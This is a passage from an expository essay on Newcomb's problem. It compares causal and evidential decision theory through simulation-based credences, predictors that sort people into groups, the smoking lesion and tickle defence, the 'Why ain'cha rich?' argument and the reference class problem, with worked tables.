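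This function is a majority vote with some noise. Suppose that at each awakening Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea, then does what most of them did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. A majority cooperates with probability m = 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora cooperates with probability

(5/6) × m + (1/6) × (1 − m) = 1/6 + (2/3) × m,

which is F(p). The two awakenings involve six simulations, and there is one real Dorothea, so thirding gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation.

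If she is the real Dorothea, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her act matters only when the other two simulations in her group disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises Theodora's probability of cooperating at that awakening by 2/3. This is worth 3 to Dorothea, provided that Theodora also cooperates at the other awakening, which has probability F(p). So

U(cooperate) − U(defect) = (6/7) × 3 × 2p(1 − p) × (2/3) × F(p) − (1/7) × 2.

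The difference is zero at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88, so CDT allows both policies. CDT also allows p = 0, where the difference is −2/7 and Dorothea has no reason to stop defecting. The difference is also −2/7 at p = 1, so CDT rules out certain cooperation. Her expected payoff, judged in advance, is 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)², which gives the following values.

| Policy | Ex ante expected payoff | Does CDT allow it? |
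|---|---|---|
| Always defect (p = 0) | 2.08 | Yes |
| p ≈ 0.36 | 1.68, the lowest possible | Yes |
| p ≈ 0.88 | 2.19, the highest possible | Yes |
| Always cooperate (p = 1) | 2.08 | No |

CDT therefore allows both the best policy and the worst, which is to cooperate 36 per cent of the time. The worst policy is at least unstable, because Dorothea would prefer to cooperate if she expected to cooperate slightly more often than that, and would prefer to defect if she expected to cooperate slightly less often. But always defecting is stable, as is always taking both boxes when a predictor follows the majority of three simulations.

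### Jumps and shared coin tosses

The method can fail if F has a jump. Cooper and colleagues describe an agent who receives a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned it if there was any chance that she would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to her, abstaining 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100. F(p), the probability of poison, is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at every higher p, so the best policy is never to drink.

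Suppose the agent expects to follow a policy of not drinking the wine. If she is the real agent, the wine is safe, and she would gain 1 by drinking it. If she is in the predictor's position, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent will not drink. Drinking is therefore the better choice if she gives any credence to being the real agent. No theory of self-locating belief can avoid this result while meeting two modest conditions. First, the agent must give some credence to being an exact copy of herself that has a chance of existing, and treat her choice in that position as making the corresponding act more likely. Second, she must give no credence to situations that cannot arise under her policy.

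Nozick's rule also creates a jump, at p = 1, because the box stays empty for anyone who randomises. The constructions therefore do not cover his original problem, although the impossibility proof concerns only the wine case.

The results also require the agent and her copies to randomise independently. In another example, the agent can pay $1 to open one of two boxes, or decline. The predictor simulates her and puts $3 in the box the simulation did not open, or in a random box if the simulation declined. If she and the simulation toss separate coins, she does best to open a box at random, which gains her 50 cents on average, and CDT recommends the same.

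Now suppose that both copies' coins always land the same way, as they might if the predictor copied a program along with the seed of its random-number generator. Whichever box she opens is then empty, so she should decline. Yet declining cannot be rational under CDT. Whatever she thinks the simulation did, one of the boxes has at least an even chance of containing $3, and she would pay $1 for that chance if she were the real agent. If she were the simulation and expected the real agent to decline, she would be indifferent.

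### A belief, or a way of reaching the desired answer?

These credences can be hard to take as beliefs. Suppose Dorothea wears red shoes and her twin, Theodora, wears blue ones. If Dorothea may give credence only to being someone who sees what she sees, she can rule out being Theodora by looking at her feet, and CDT may again recommend defecting. Cooper and colleagues therefore let an agent give credence to being in positions where she would have different observations, so Dorothea can see her red shoes and still give positive credence to being Theodora.

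The size of the credence is also partly arbitrary. Any predictor that one can model with N simulations can also be modelled with N + 1, by ignoring one of them. Cooper and colleagues also give a more general method, which dispenses with explicit simulations and assigns the prediction a weight w, against a weight of 1 for the real agent. In Newcomb's problem her credence in being the prediction is then s = w/(1 + w). The method allows infinitely many values of w. If she is the prediction, taking one box instead of two raises the probability of a full box by F′(p)/w, where F′(p) is the slope of F. So

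U(one box) − U(both boxes) = s × (F′(p)/w) × M − (1 − s) × K = (F′(p) × M − K)/(1 + w).

A larger w cannot change which act is better, because it makes her more confident that she is the prediction but reduces the effect of her act in that case by just enough to compensate. When F is a straight line, its slope is R1 + R2 − 1, so CDT recommends taking one box exactly when R1 + R2 > 1 + K/M. This is also EDT's threshold, because the agent's beliefs about who she is bring in the correlation that CDT ordinarily ignores.

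The same thing happens in a second version of the twins' story, in which Dorothea takes a drug that may confuse her and Theodora cooperates with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). No finite number of simulations reproduces a square root, but the other methods apply. One local model gives Dorothea a credence of 2/3 that she is at one of Theodora's awakenings, while the general method gives 5/6 with the weights Cooper and colleagues choose. Both support always cooperating, which is the best policy.

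Cooper and colleagues do constrain the construction by not letting the credences depend on the payoffs, so an agent cannot adjust her credences to suit the prizes on offer. They also say that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies. They suggest a reason for holding such beliefs, which is that perhaps whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. An agent who believes that a prediction will match her act exactly might then treat the prediction as an exact copy of herself.

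To function as the chooser does, however, a predictor must match her act and also respond as she does when the reasons change. A card with "one box" printed on it matches a one-boxer's act, but it would have read the same if she had taken both boxes. A predictor could respond to reasons as she does without copying her whole mind. *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, a forum post, argues that cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma requires only that the players share a decision algorithm, which is much smaller than a mind. A predictor might likewise work through the considerations that settle her choice and leave out her memories and senses.

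A fragment of the agent's reasoning may be enough for FDT, where what matters is whether her decision procedure is also run elsewhere. It is less clearly enough for the self-location argument, because on Neal's version she can rule out being anything without experiences, and the fragment may well have none. She could accept the fragment as a copy of herself if she identifies by function alone, but she would need to defend that view of what she is.

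### A predictor who knows only her nationality

A predictor who sees only the agent's passport fails even the functional test. Suppose half the players come from country A, where 80 per cent take one box, and half from country B, where 20 per cent do. The predictor fills the box for everyone from A and nobody from B, so R1 and R2 are both 0.8. The agent knows these figures but not which country has which rate. Her choice is evidence about how people from her country choose, and so about whether the box is full.

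If the dependence function F is a straight line between its end points, F(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. A different predictor has the same function if it simulates her with probability 0.6 and otherwise tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fill the box. A thirder facing that predictor has a credence of 0.6/1.6, or 0.375, that she is the simulation, and CDT favours taking one box by $374,375. If F contained everything relevant, she should reason in the same way about the passport.

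But she knows the predictor only read a passport. The prediction involved no reasoning like hers, and the predictor would have read the same thing whatever she had thought about the boxes. A credence of 0.375 in being a simulation would contradict what she knows about the method, and any credence in being the prediction would need a different justification. Without one, s is zero and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

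She also cannot defend the credence on the grounds that it leads to the ex ante optimal policy, because Cooper and colleagues define that policy by EDT's standard. They note that when a predictor goes by a person's genes, a commitment to one-boxing made after her birth has no effect on the prediction. CDT would therefore advise her, even in advance, to commit to taking both boxes. The same is true if the predictor goes by her nationality and the commitment leaves it unchanged. But if a predictor has yet to simulate her, a commitment made now would change what the simulation does, so CDT would recommend committing to one box.

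## What should you choose if the predictor goes by the group you belong to?

A predictor that uses a trait listed in the chooser's passport needs to know only that trait and how often people who share it take one box. Neal works out how such a predictor could operate and what the chooser should believe about it. The predictor doesn't run a copy of the chooser, so she can't be such a copy, and CDT recommends taking both boxes however much she knows. EDT's recommendation depends on what she knows about her group.

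### Sorting people into groups

Neal's predictor divides the population into categories that do not overlap. Four yes-or-no questions give sixteen of them, for instance whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. Each category has three numbers:

- w is the share of the population that belongs to it.
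- q is the share of its members who would take one box.
- p is the probability with which the predictor expects one-boxing from a member, and so fills the opaque box.

The predictor measures w and q, then chooses p. It can find w by counting, and q by watching subjects it has deceived about its record. To deceive them, it might bribe people to pose as satisfied past participants. If the measured rates do not allow the accuracy it claimed, it repeats the process with a new sample and a different claim until the claim matches the accuracy it can achieve, after which it can tell people the truth.

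Narrow categories can give better predictions but need more data. Twenty yes-or-no questions produce more than a million categories, and measuring each one directly would take hundreds of millions of subjects. Neal proposes a statistical model that relates the answers and the choice only in pairs, which leaves 231 unknowns. Such a model is at best roughly true. The predictor can allow for that by using the model only to sort people into bands, such as those with an estimated 10 to 20 per cent chance of one-boxing, and then measuring q in each band with a fresh sample.

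### Why the predictor has to randomise

The obvious rule is to predict whatever most members of a category do. Neal wants the predictor to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, and the obvious rule achieves that only by coincidence. Summing over the categories,

R1 = Σ (w × q × p) / Σ (w × q)

R2 = Σ (w × (1 − q) × (1 − p)) / Σ (w × (1 − q)).

R1 is the proportion of one-boxers whose choice the predictor predicts correctly. R2 is the corresponding proportion for two-boxers.

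Neal's example has two groups.

| | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population (w) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One-boxing rate (q) | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| One-boxers, as a share of everyone | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Two-boxers, as a share of everyone | 0.76 | 0.09 |

Under the majority rule, the predictor fills the box for everyone in the small group and nobody in the large one. It is then right about 0.11/0.15 of the one-boxers, or 0.733, and about 0.76/0.85 of the two-boxers, or 0.894. To make these equal, it has to fill the box for some members of the large group as well, choosing them at random. If it does so with probability p,

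(0.04p + 0.11)/0.15 = 0.76(1 − p)/0.85,

which gives p = 0.139 and an accuracy of 0.770 for both kinds of chooser. No other pair of probabilities gives a higher equal accuracy.

Randomising lowers the predictor's overall accuracy from 0.87 to 0.77. It also weakens the evidence that a choice provides, since R1 + R2 falls from 1.63 to 1.54. Both sums are far above EDT's threshold of 1.001, so EDT and CDT can conflict under either rule. Equal accuracy simplifies the problem, but Neal accepts that it is not essential.

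Requiring equal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers can also lead to predictions that look perverse. Suppose a tenth of the population belongs to a group in which 40 per cent take one box, and nobody outside that group ever does. Under the majority rule, the predictor would predict two-boxing for everyone and be wrong about every one-boxer. The highest accuracy the predictor can achieve equally for one-boxers and two-boxers is 94.1 per cent. To do so, it fills the box for 94.1 per cent of the group, although most of the group's members take both boxes. Nearly all the two-boxers in that group therefore get $1,001,000.

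### What she knows about her group

Return to the example with an accuracy of 0.770, and suppose the chooser knows every number in it but not which group she is in. This would be odd if the groups depended on age or birthplace, but natural if they depended on brain volume or a gene variant. She starts with a probability of 0.2 that she is in the small group. Taking one box would raise it to 0.11/0.15, or 0.733, because most one-boxers are there. Taking both would lower it to 0.09/0.85, or 0.106. So

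P(full | one box) = 0.733 × 1 + 0.267 × 0.139 = 0.770

P(full | both boxes) = 0.106 × 1 + 0.894 × 0.139 = 0.230.

Her choice is evidence about her group, which determines how likely the box is to be full. Within a group, her choice and the prediction are independent. If she didn't know w, q or p either, she would still reach 0.770, because the equal-accuracy condition guarantees it whatever their values.

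If she also knows her group, she knows the probability of a full box before she chooses. That probability is the same whichever act she chooses, because given her group, her act is no further evidence about the prediction. The table gives the values EDT assigns.

| What she knows about her group | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know which it is | $770,000 | $231,000 |
| It is the large group | $139,000 | $140,000 |
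| It is the small group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

A follower of EDT therefore takes one box if she doesn't know which group she belongs to, but would take both if she learned her group, whichever it was. The predictor's method and accuracy are the same in all three rows.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, tell a story in which the chooser knows too much in this way, though they meant it to favour one-boxing. On a game show, an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 per cent of the time, has interviewed two contestants. The first, a single working parent of three, takes one box and wins the million. The second is a philosophy graduate student, and Cassandra asked her only whether she was one. Her classmates have just scoffed at the parent's choice, and she takes both boxes and wins $1,000.

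Neal points out that the student could have worked out that the opaque box was empty, because she knew what Cassandra had asked and what philosophy students overwhelmingly do. The box might as well have been transparent to her, and taking only that box would have left her with nothing. EDT therefore endorses her choice, and her small winnings don't count against it.

To restore the conflict, Neal imagines that the student has just begun her studies after a career in military intelligence and that her classmates keep quiet, so she has no idea what philosophy students usually do. If she considers herself typical of them, her own choice is evidence of what Cassandra expected, and EDT recommends one box. But her unusual past may give her reason to doubt that she is typical.

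### When she knows her group but not its habits

The student who has heard no opinions knows her group but not its one-boxing rate. Neal thinks most people would be in this position. As evidence, he cites Nozick's remark that people divide almost evenly on the problem and that many on each side think the other side is silly. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker recalled that he first thought nearly everyone would take both boxes, so a predictor could be right 90 per cent of the time by always predicting that. He later learned he was wrong about what people do.

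Neal calculates what such a person should believe when there are two groups. She knows their sizes but treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each. She then learns that the predictor's accuracy is 0.7. This rules out values of q that are too similar, because telling the groups apart doesn't help if they behave the same way. With only two groups, p must also be either at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 in each. The predictor therefore mostly expects people in her group to take one box or mostly expects them to take two, and she does not know which. If she takes one box, high values of q for her group become more likely, which makes a high value of p more likely too.

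The table shows the probability she should assign to the predictor having been right about her, which is the same whether she takes one box or both. The last column applies EDT's formula to this probability.

| Her group's share of the population | Probability that the predictor is right about her | Advantage of one box under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.704 | $407,000 |
| 0.80 | 0.717 | $433,000 |
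| 0.50 | 0.700 | $399,000 |
| 0.20 | 0.631 | $261,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.620 | $239,000 |

If the groups are equal in size, the chooser should put the chance that the predictor is right about her at exactly 0.7, because nothing she knows distinguishes her group from the other. If the groups are unequal, the chance is lower for a member of the smaller group (0.631) than for a member of the larger one (0.717). The average across both groups is still 0.8 × 0.717 + 0.2 × 0.631 = 0.70. All of these figures are well above the EDT threshold of 0.5005, so EDT recommends taking one box whichever group she belongs to.

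Neal also considers people who start with opinions about how common one-boxing is in each group. In his most extreme case, someone whose group makes up 20 per cent of the population expects two-boxing to be common everywhere, and especially in the other group. She should think the predictor is right with probability 0.769 if she takes one box but only 0.287 if she takes both, because she thinks most of the few one-boxers belong to her group, so the predictor probably fills the box for people like her whatever they do. Neal regards these probabilities as too far from 0.7 for a proper Newcomb problem. But EDT still recommends taking one box, because they add up to 1.056, which is more than the 1.001 required. The expected payoff is $55,000 higher than for taking both.

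EDT therefore changes its recommendation only if her knowledge screens off her act almost completely. With the usual prize money, the difference her act makes to the probability of a full box must be one in a thousand or less. If the prize were only $10,000, that difference would have to exceed 0.1 for EDT to recommend one box, and EDT would recommend both boxes to this person.

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) reaches a related conclusion, that the player's best choice depends on what she thinks the predictor knows beyond what she knows herself. She should prefer two boxes if she does not expect this extra information to reduce the predictor's uncertainty about her decision enough, and one box if she believes it makes the predictor nearly omniscient. The graduate student whom Cassandra asked a single question is a case with very little extra information, since Cassandra had learned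 nothing about her that the student did not already know.

### The case for taking both boxes

Where the theories disagree about group prediction, Neal sides with CDT. He argues from the smoking lesion, where he knows of nobody who thinks that a person who enjoys smoking should abstain. Defenders of EDT can explain this judgement too. Her desire to smoke is already evidence that she has the lesion, and given that desire, smoking is no further evidence of it. The son's preference plays the same role in Nozick's story.

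Neal changes the story to rule out that explanation. Everyone has an equally strong desire to smoke and knows that smoking does not cause cancer, yet smokers still get cancer more often. The lesion must then affect how people decide, by making them more likely to adopt a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. A person's desire to smoke is no longer evidence that she has the lesion, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. Neal thinks she should still smoke, because abstaining would not remove the lesion. He compares her to someone who notices that people she considers rational get cancer more often than those she considers irrational. She would hardly try to protect her health by making decisions she thought were irrational.

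Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, argues that no realistic lesion could work like this. It would also have to cause smoking in people who had never heard of the correlation, and for them the two theories give the same advice. Neal replies that we can suppose everyone has heard of it. Ellery Eells objected that rational people all use the same decision rule, whether or not they have the lesion. Neal answers that careful people have disagreed about decision theory for decades, which means many of them must be using a mistaken rule while trying to be rational.

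Neal next considers an *impersonal Newcomb problem*, in which the predictor makes a single prediction for a whole population, say the adults of Toronto. Participants learn that either 80 or 20 per cent of the population would take one box, and the predictor knows which. Everyone's opaque box contains the million if the share is 80 per cent and is empty if it is 20 per cent.

A participant who knows no more than this may give each possibility a probability of ½. If she sees herself as a typical Torontonian, she has a 0.8 chance of taking one box if most people do and a 0.2 chance if most people don't. By Bayes' rule,

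P(full | one box) = (½ × 0.8) / (½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2) = 0.8,

and P(full | both boxes) is 0.2. EDT values one box at $800,000 and both at $201,000. CDT recommends both boxes, as usual.

In this problem, two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers in the same city. They get $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if most people take one box, and $1,000 rather than nothing if most take both. Neal hopes readers will find two-boxing clearly right here and then accept it when the predictor sorts the same people into several groups. The argument should persuade anyone who would smoke in the revised lesion case and take both boxes in Toronto. A consistent follower of EDT may reject both choices, and Neal grants that some people would take one box in Toronto.

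Neal suspects that they are misled by not knowing which causes are at work. The lesion story has one unknown fact, whereas a Torontonian's choice might resemble her neighbours' because of the climate, shared genes or a book they all bought. He also imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians where the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because it has seen the church lists, library records or bowling scores. If the chooser knew exactly how any of these was linked to her choice, she would take both boxes. Neal concludes that she should also take both when she does not know.

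Viger and colleagues accept a similar causal picture but draw the opposite conclusion. They think a person's psychological make-up causes both the prediction and, if she is rational, her choice. They compare her decision to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the club has struck the ball, but a golfer who plans to leave it out will strike the ball badly. Likewise, only someone disposed to go through with one-boxing will make the right impression at the interview. They agree that if a friend who was never interviewed replaces her at the last minute, the friend should take both boxes.

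The comparison works better for a predictor that examines the contestant's resolve than for one that goes by her nationality or course of study. If Cassandra asks only what the contestant studies, her resolve can't affect the prediction. If the friend is also a philosophy graduate student, Cassandra would have put the same contents in the box for the friend, so the friend's choice is as closely correlated with the contents as the contestant's would have been. If the friend should take both boxes, it's hard to see why the contestant should not.

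### Paying to learn her group

Neal's final step infers what a participant should do when she doesn't know the causes from what she would do if she did. This is the step that defenders of EDT reject. The philosopher John Pollock supported a similar step with a story in which the predictor goes by a gene variant and a participant can take a test for it. She would take both boxes whichever variant the test revealed. Pollock inferred that she should take both without the test, and should not pay $500 for it.

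Ahmed replies that she faces different problems before and after the test. Her choice is a sign of what is in the box only before the test, so different choices can be rational at the two times. He says that anyone who insists otherwise is assuming that only causal relations matter, which begs the question against EDT.

His reply is consistent, but it means EDT gives odd advice about the test. Suppose the chooser in the two-group example can learn her group for $500. If buying the test is no evidence about her group, the box is full with probability 0.8 × 0.139 + 0.2, or 0.311. She would take both boxes after the test, so under EDT buying it is worth about $311,000, far less than the $770,000 for taking one box untested. EDT therefore tells her to refuse the test even if it is free. If buying the test is as strong a sign of being in the small group as taking one box is, buying it is worth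 $770,500 under EDT, and she should pay. Neal considers advice to pay in the revised lesion case and calls it clearly irrational, since the person pays for information and then does the same thing whatever the result.

Neal's final step is close to a causal dominance principle, which roughly says that an act is better if it has better results in every state that the agent cannot influence. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells (2017) offer counterexamples to such a principle, which they call the crucial premise of the standard argument for two-boxing. They still defend two-boxing, by appealing to a link between rational choice, guidance and the value an act actually has. A flaw in the dominance principle would therefore not by itself justify taking one box.

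### The argument from average returns

Another argument for one-boxing, which needs no theory of causes, is that one-boxers end up richer. Philosophers call it "Why ain'cha rich?", and Ahmed and Price (2011) defend it in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*. As Weatherson (2024) sets out their version in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, everyone can see beforehand that one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers, yet CDT commits people to two-boxing. Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is the rational choice.

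The average must include only people with the same evidence. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer named Erica refuses to compare her winnings with those of a man who knew his box contained the million, because he faced a different choice. She also sets aside lucky individuals and asks what a person would make on average by choosing the same way many times.

The two-group example meets Erica's conditions if nobody knows her own group. One-boxers average $770,000 and two-boxers $231,000, but within each group, two-boxers average $1,000 more than one-boxers. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arises because 73 per cent of one-boxers belong to the small group, whose boxes are always full, compared with 11 per cent of two-boxers.

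Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* reports the two-boxers' standard response, which is that one-boxers tend to do better, but not because they choose better. In this example, one-boxers do better because more of them come from the group with full boxes. If everyone were made to take one box after the predictor had filled the boxes, the average would be about $311,000, compared with about $312,000 if everyone were made to take both.

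The impersonal problem has the same pattern. Neal says that the argument from riches fails there, which is true within one city, but Erica could average over many cities, half of them with a majority of one-boxers. One-boxers would then average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, although two-boxers are $1,000 richer in each city. The impersonal problem therefore doesn't refute the argument from averages, but it makes it easier to see that the difference lies between cities and not between the choices people make within them.

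Weatherson attacks the argument more generally, with a game in which EDT predictably does worse than one version of CDT. The player sees how a coin lands and says "up" or "down". A demon who has predicted her strategy then guesses how the coin fell. A follower of EDT says "up" on heads and "down" on tails, so the demon can work out the result from her answer. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. A follower of the version of CDT developed by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow says "up" every time, so the demon has to guess at random. Her four possible payoffs are 40, 400, 40 and 28, an average of 127. If higher average returns proved a theory right, this game would refute EDT just as Newcomb's problem is supposed to refute CDT. Weatherson concludes only that defenders of EDT cannot consistently rely on the argument, not that EDT is false.

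Ahmed and Price had already faced a different counterexample, from Frank Arntzenius, in which followers of EDT were also supposed to do predictably worse. They replied in part that he had averaged over an inappropriate population of acts. Followers of EDT and CDT also disagree about which population to average over when the predictor goes by group. A follower of EDT averages over everyone who shares her evidence, which includes both groups as long as she does not know which one she belongs to. A follower of CDT averages over the people who had the same chance of finding a full box, and among them two-boxers always do better.

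## Which group's statistics apply to you once you know more about yourself?

Under EDT, a chooser should average over everyone who shares her evidence. Taken literally, that group contains only her, since nobody else has exactly her memories, education and state of mind. Nobody can collect statistics on a group of one, so to use statistics she has to ignore some of what she knows about herself, and the frequency she arrives at depends on what she ignores.

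Choosing which group's statistics to apply is known as the reference class problem. Each person belongs to many groups, the same behaviour is more common in some than in others, and the frequencies alone don't determine which group to use. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest group for which one has reliable statistics. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, gives a modern treatment. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that the problem is milder for someone who makes many predictions at once, but that purely statistical tools can't solve it for an individual. That favours the predictor, which only has to be right on average, over the chooser, who makes a single decision about herself.

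### A predictor that fails for some people

In an invented example, a predictor examines 1,000 people, half of whom take one box, and predicts 90 per cent of their choices correctly. Its predictions are no more accurate than a coin toss for the 100 people who have changed careers.

| | One-boxers it gets right | Two-boxers it gets right | Accuracy | Advantage of one box under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
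| Everyone | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 0.90 | $799,000 |
| Never changed career | 425 of 450 | 425 of 450 | 0.944 | about $888,000 |
| Changed career | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.50 | −$1,000 |

A chooser who has changed careers and knows these figures should think the opaque box is equally likely to be full whether she takes one box or both, so EDT recommends taking both. If she hasn't seen the results broken down by career, 0.90 may be the best figure she has.

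Suppose she also plays chess, and the predictor is right about 190 of the 200 chess players. Nobody has counted the chess players who changed careers. If there are ten of them, the predictor could be right about all ten or none. Neither of her two groups contains the other, so Reichenbach's advice doesn't help her choose between 0.50 and 0.95.

The more accurate the predictor is overall, the fewer people can be in her position. If it does no better than chance for a share g of the population, its overall accuracy R is at most 1 − g/2, so g is at most 2(1 − R). This limit is 20 per cent of people when R = 0.9, but only 0.02 per cent when R = 0.9999.

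### Beliefs about a random participant and beliefs about oneself

In 1981 Eells distinguished two types of belief that are easy to confuse here. Neal reports that Type-A beliefs are about a randomly selected participant, and Type-B beliefs are about the particular person deciding. The predictor's track record supports a Type-A belief, but EDT requires a Type-B belief, which is the chooser's own probability that the predictor is right about her.

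The two probabilities are equal if she has no reason to think that she is special. Ahmed builds this into the problem in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* by stipulating that anyone facing it "has no evidence that relevantly distinguishes him now from" everyone else who ever faces it. This condition concerns her evidence, so the career-changer still meets it if she has no idea that the predictor does badly with people like her. She may also know any number of facts about herself, such as her shoe size, that do not change the probability that the predictor is right given her choice.

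The condition preserves the conflict between EDT and CDT, but it also limits who faces Newcomb's problem. Someone whose evidence sets her apart can't use the published accuracy and has to work out the predictor's accuracy in her own case.

Sjölander similarly points out that the average causal effect of an act on a randomly drawn agent can differ from its effect on a particular agent. He proposes a "personal decision theory", under which an agent chooses the act that she estimates would bring her the most. If her choice doesn't influence the prediction, personal facts don't affect this comparison, because taking both boxes would bring her $1,000 more than taking one, whoever she is. Under EDT, however, personal facts can reverse the recommendation.

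### How much difference one private fact makes

Neal calculates how much a private fact should change a chooser's estimate. His predictor sorts people into two categories of equal size and correctly predicts 70 per cent of one-boxers and 70 per cent of two-boxers. People also differ in a trait that the predictor doesn't use, such as having read Nozick's essay or getting a headache while deliberating. The trait is equally common in both categories.

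The chooser knows her category, her trait and how common each is, but not how often people with each combination of category and trait take one box. As in his calculation without the trait, she starts by treating all rates as equally likely, but she does this separately for each of the four combinations. She then learns that the predictor can achieve an accuracy of 0.7. The table shows the resulting probability that the predictor is right about her, which is the same whether she takes one box or both, and what follows under EDT.

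| Share of people who have her trait | Probability that the predictor is right about her | Advantage of one box under EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.735 | $469,000 |
| 0.60 | 0.725 | $449,000 |
| 0.50 | 0.700 | $399,000 |
| 0.40 | 0.662 | $323,000 |
| 0.20 | 0.562 | $123,000 |

A person with the rarer trait gets a low figure because her choice is mainly evidence about people who share that trait. They make up only a fifth of her category, and the predictor bases each prediction on the habits of the whole category. On the same assumptions, an even rarer trait would bring the figure closer to 0.5. If she expected people with her trait to choose much as others in her category do, her choice would also be evidence about those others, and the figure would stay closer to 0.7.

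EDT still recommends taking one box at 0.562, since the threshold is 0.5005. The prize would have to be below about $8,000 for EDT to recommend taking both boxes. Private knowledge of this kind therefore weakens the case for one-boxing but does not reverse EDT's recommendation.

If she doesn't know how common her trait is, the figure can return to 0.700. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that 80 per cent or 20 per cent of people have some trait, and then notices that she has it. This raises her probability that 80 per cent of people have it from 0.5 to 0.8. Her probability that the predictor is right about her is then 0.8 × 0.735 + 0.2 × 0.562, or 0.70. Neal proves more generally that if her prior beliefs treat all the categories and traits alike, the published accuracy still applies to her after she learns which ones she has.

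Real people know many things about themselves, and Neal considers this the biggest threat to a valid Newcomb problem based on group statistics. For example, a participant might think of an argument for taking both boxes that seems clever and unusual to her. She may then doubt that a predictor who knows only her category expected her to take both. Neal suggests that the predictor could keep its categories secret, or use categories so narrow that traits rare in the population are common within them. Neither measure would remove the doubts of someone who has good evidence that her way of thinking is rare in every group the predictor could have used.

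### How a felt inclination can settle the matter

Some private facts not only reduce the predictor's accuracy for one person but also stop her choice from being evidence of the prediction. Defenders of EDT treat the desire to smoke in a similar way in the smoking lesion case. They hold that once a person knows she has this desire, choosing to smoke is no further evidence that she has the lesion.

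In an invented population of 1,000 people, 500 have the lesion. Of the people with the lesion, 450 crave cigarettes, and so do 50 of the people without it. Eighty per cent of people with the craving smoke, as do 20 per cent of people without the craving, and these rates are the same whether or not they have the lesion.

| | Smokers who have the lesion | Non-smokers who have the lesion |
|---|---|---|
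| Everyone | 74% | 26% |
| People who feel the craving | 90% | 90% |
| People who do not | 10% | 10% |

Someone who considers only the first row will think that smoking is very bad news. But she knows whether she feels the craving, so she should use one of the other rows, where smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to have the lesion. If T is the fact that she feels the craving, and s is the state of having the lesion, then

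P(s | she smokes and T) = P(s | she abstains and T) = P(s | T).

Her craving screens off her act. Since she enjoys smoking, EDT then recommends it, as CDT does. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, where the "tickle" is the craving. The defence follows Reichenbach's advice by using the narrower group that she can tell she belongs to.

The same reasoning applies to a predictor that only measures which way people lean when they first hear about the boxes. A chooser who notices which way she leans can infer the prediction, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

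Neal finds the tickle defence "perhaps too clever". He suspects that nearly everyone approves of smoking in this case because they reason causally, and that the defence is an attempt to justify that judgement afterwards without mentioning causes. Ahmed remarks that someone who can sense the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion case, one that could test EDT against CDT. On this view, the defence protects EDT from one counterexample but leaves open what someone who senses nothing should do.

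### Can a chooser always find a tickle?

Eells argued that a sophisticated decision-maker always has something that plays the role of the craving. As Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Eells assumed that a common cause can make a rational person choose an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. On his account, if she knows her beliefs and desires, her act gives her no further evidence about the common cause. This knowledge is called a *metatickle*, and given it, EDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

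One objection is that people might not feel some causes, such as the lesion in Neal's revised story, which affects only the decision rule a person follows. Eells claims that rational people all follow the same rule. Neal also replies that if everyone were perfectly rational, they would all choose alike, and predicting them would be trivial.

Pollock's story about the gene variant has the same difficulty. He first supposes that the gene influences only people who have not fully solved the problem. If each variant is equally common, someone who has fully solved it and takes both boxes gets $501,000 on average, because her choice is unrelated to her gene. Neal objects that this is no longer a Newcomb problem for her, since she has no reason to expect only $1,000. He is right about the definition, but Pollock's story still shows how someone who has worked through the problem could belong to a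 group for which the predictor's overall accuracy is misleading.

Another objection to the tickle defence is that people may lack the self-knowledge it requires. Huttegger quotes Lewis, who accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But Lewis thought decision theory should also advise partly rational people, who may not know how strong their desires are until they act. Huttegger answers that CDT also makes heavy demands, such as weighing every relevant causal relationship, and that we should compare the best versions of the two theories. He adds, following Stalnaker, that an agent can have access to her beliefs without being able to put them into words.

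This reply works for comparing ideal theories, but it does not help an actual participant who cannot identify what is influencing her choice. EDT will still recommend taking only one box if her act is good enough evidence of what was predicted.

### Does deliberation remove the evidence?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that what matters is the beliefs and desires a person has at the end of deliberation. The philosopher Brian Skyrms questioned whether a follower of EDT would ever reach the state that Eells and Jeffrey had in mind.

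Let x be her current probability that she will take both boxes, and let g be P(full | one box) − P(full | both boxes), given what she knows so far. As before, one-boxing looks better under EDT as long as g is above K/M, which is 0.001. Skyrms assumed that she shifts probability towards whichever act currently looks better. He also assumed that g shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act, because by then she knows her own state of mind.

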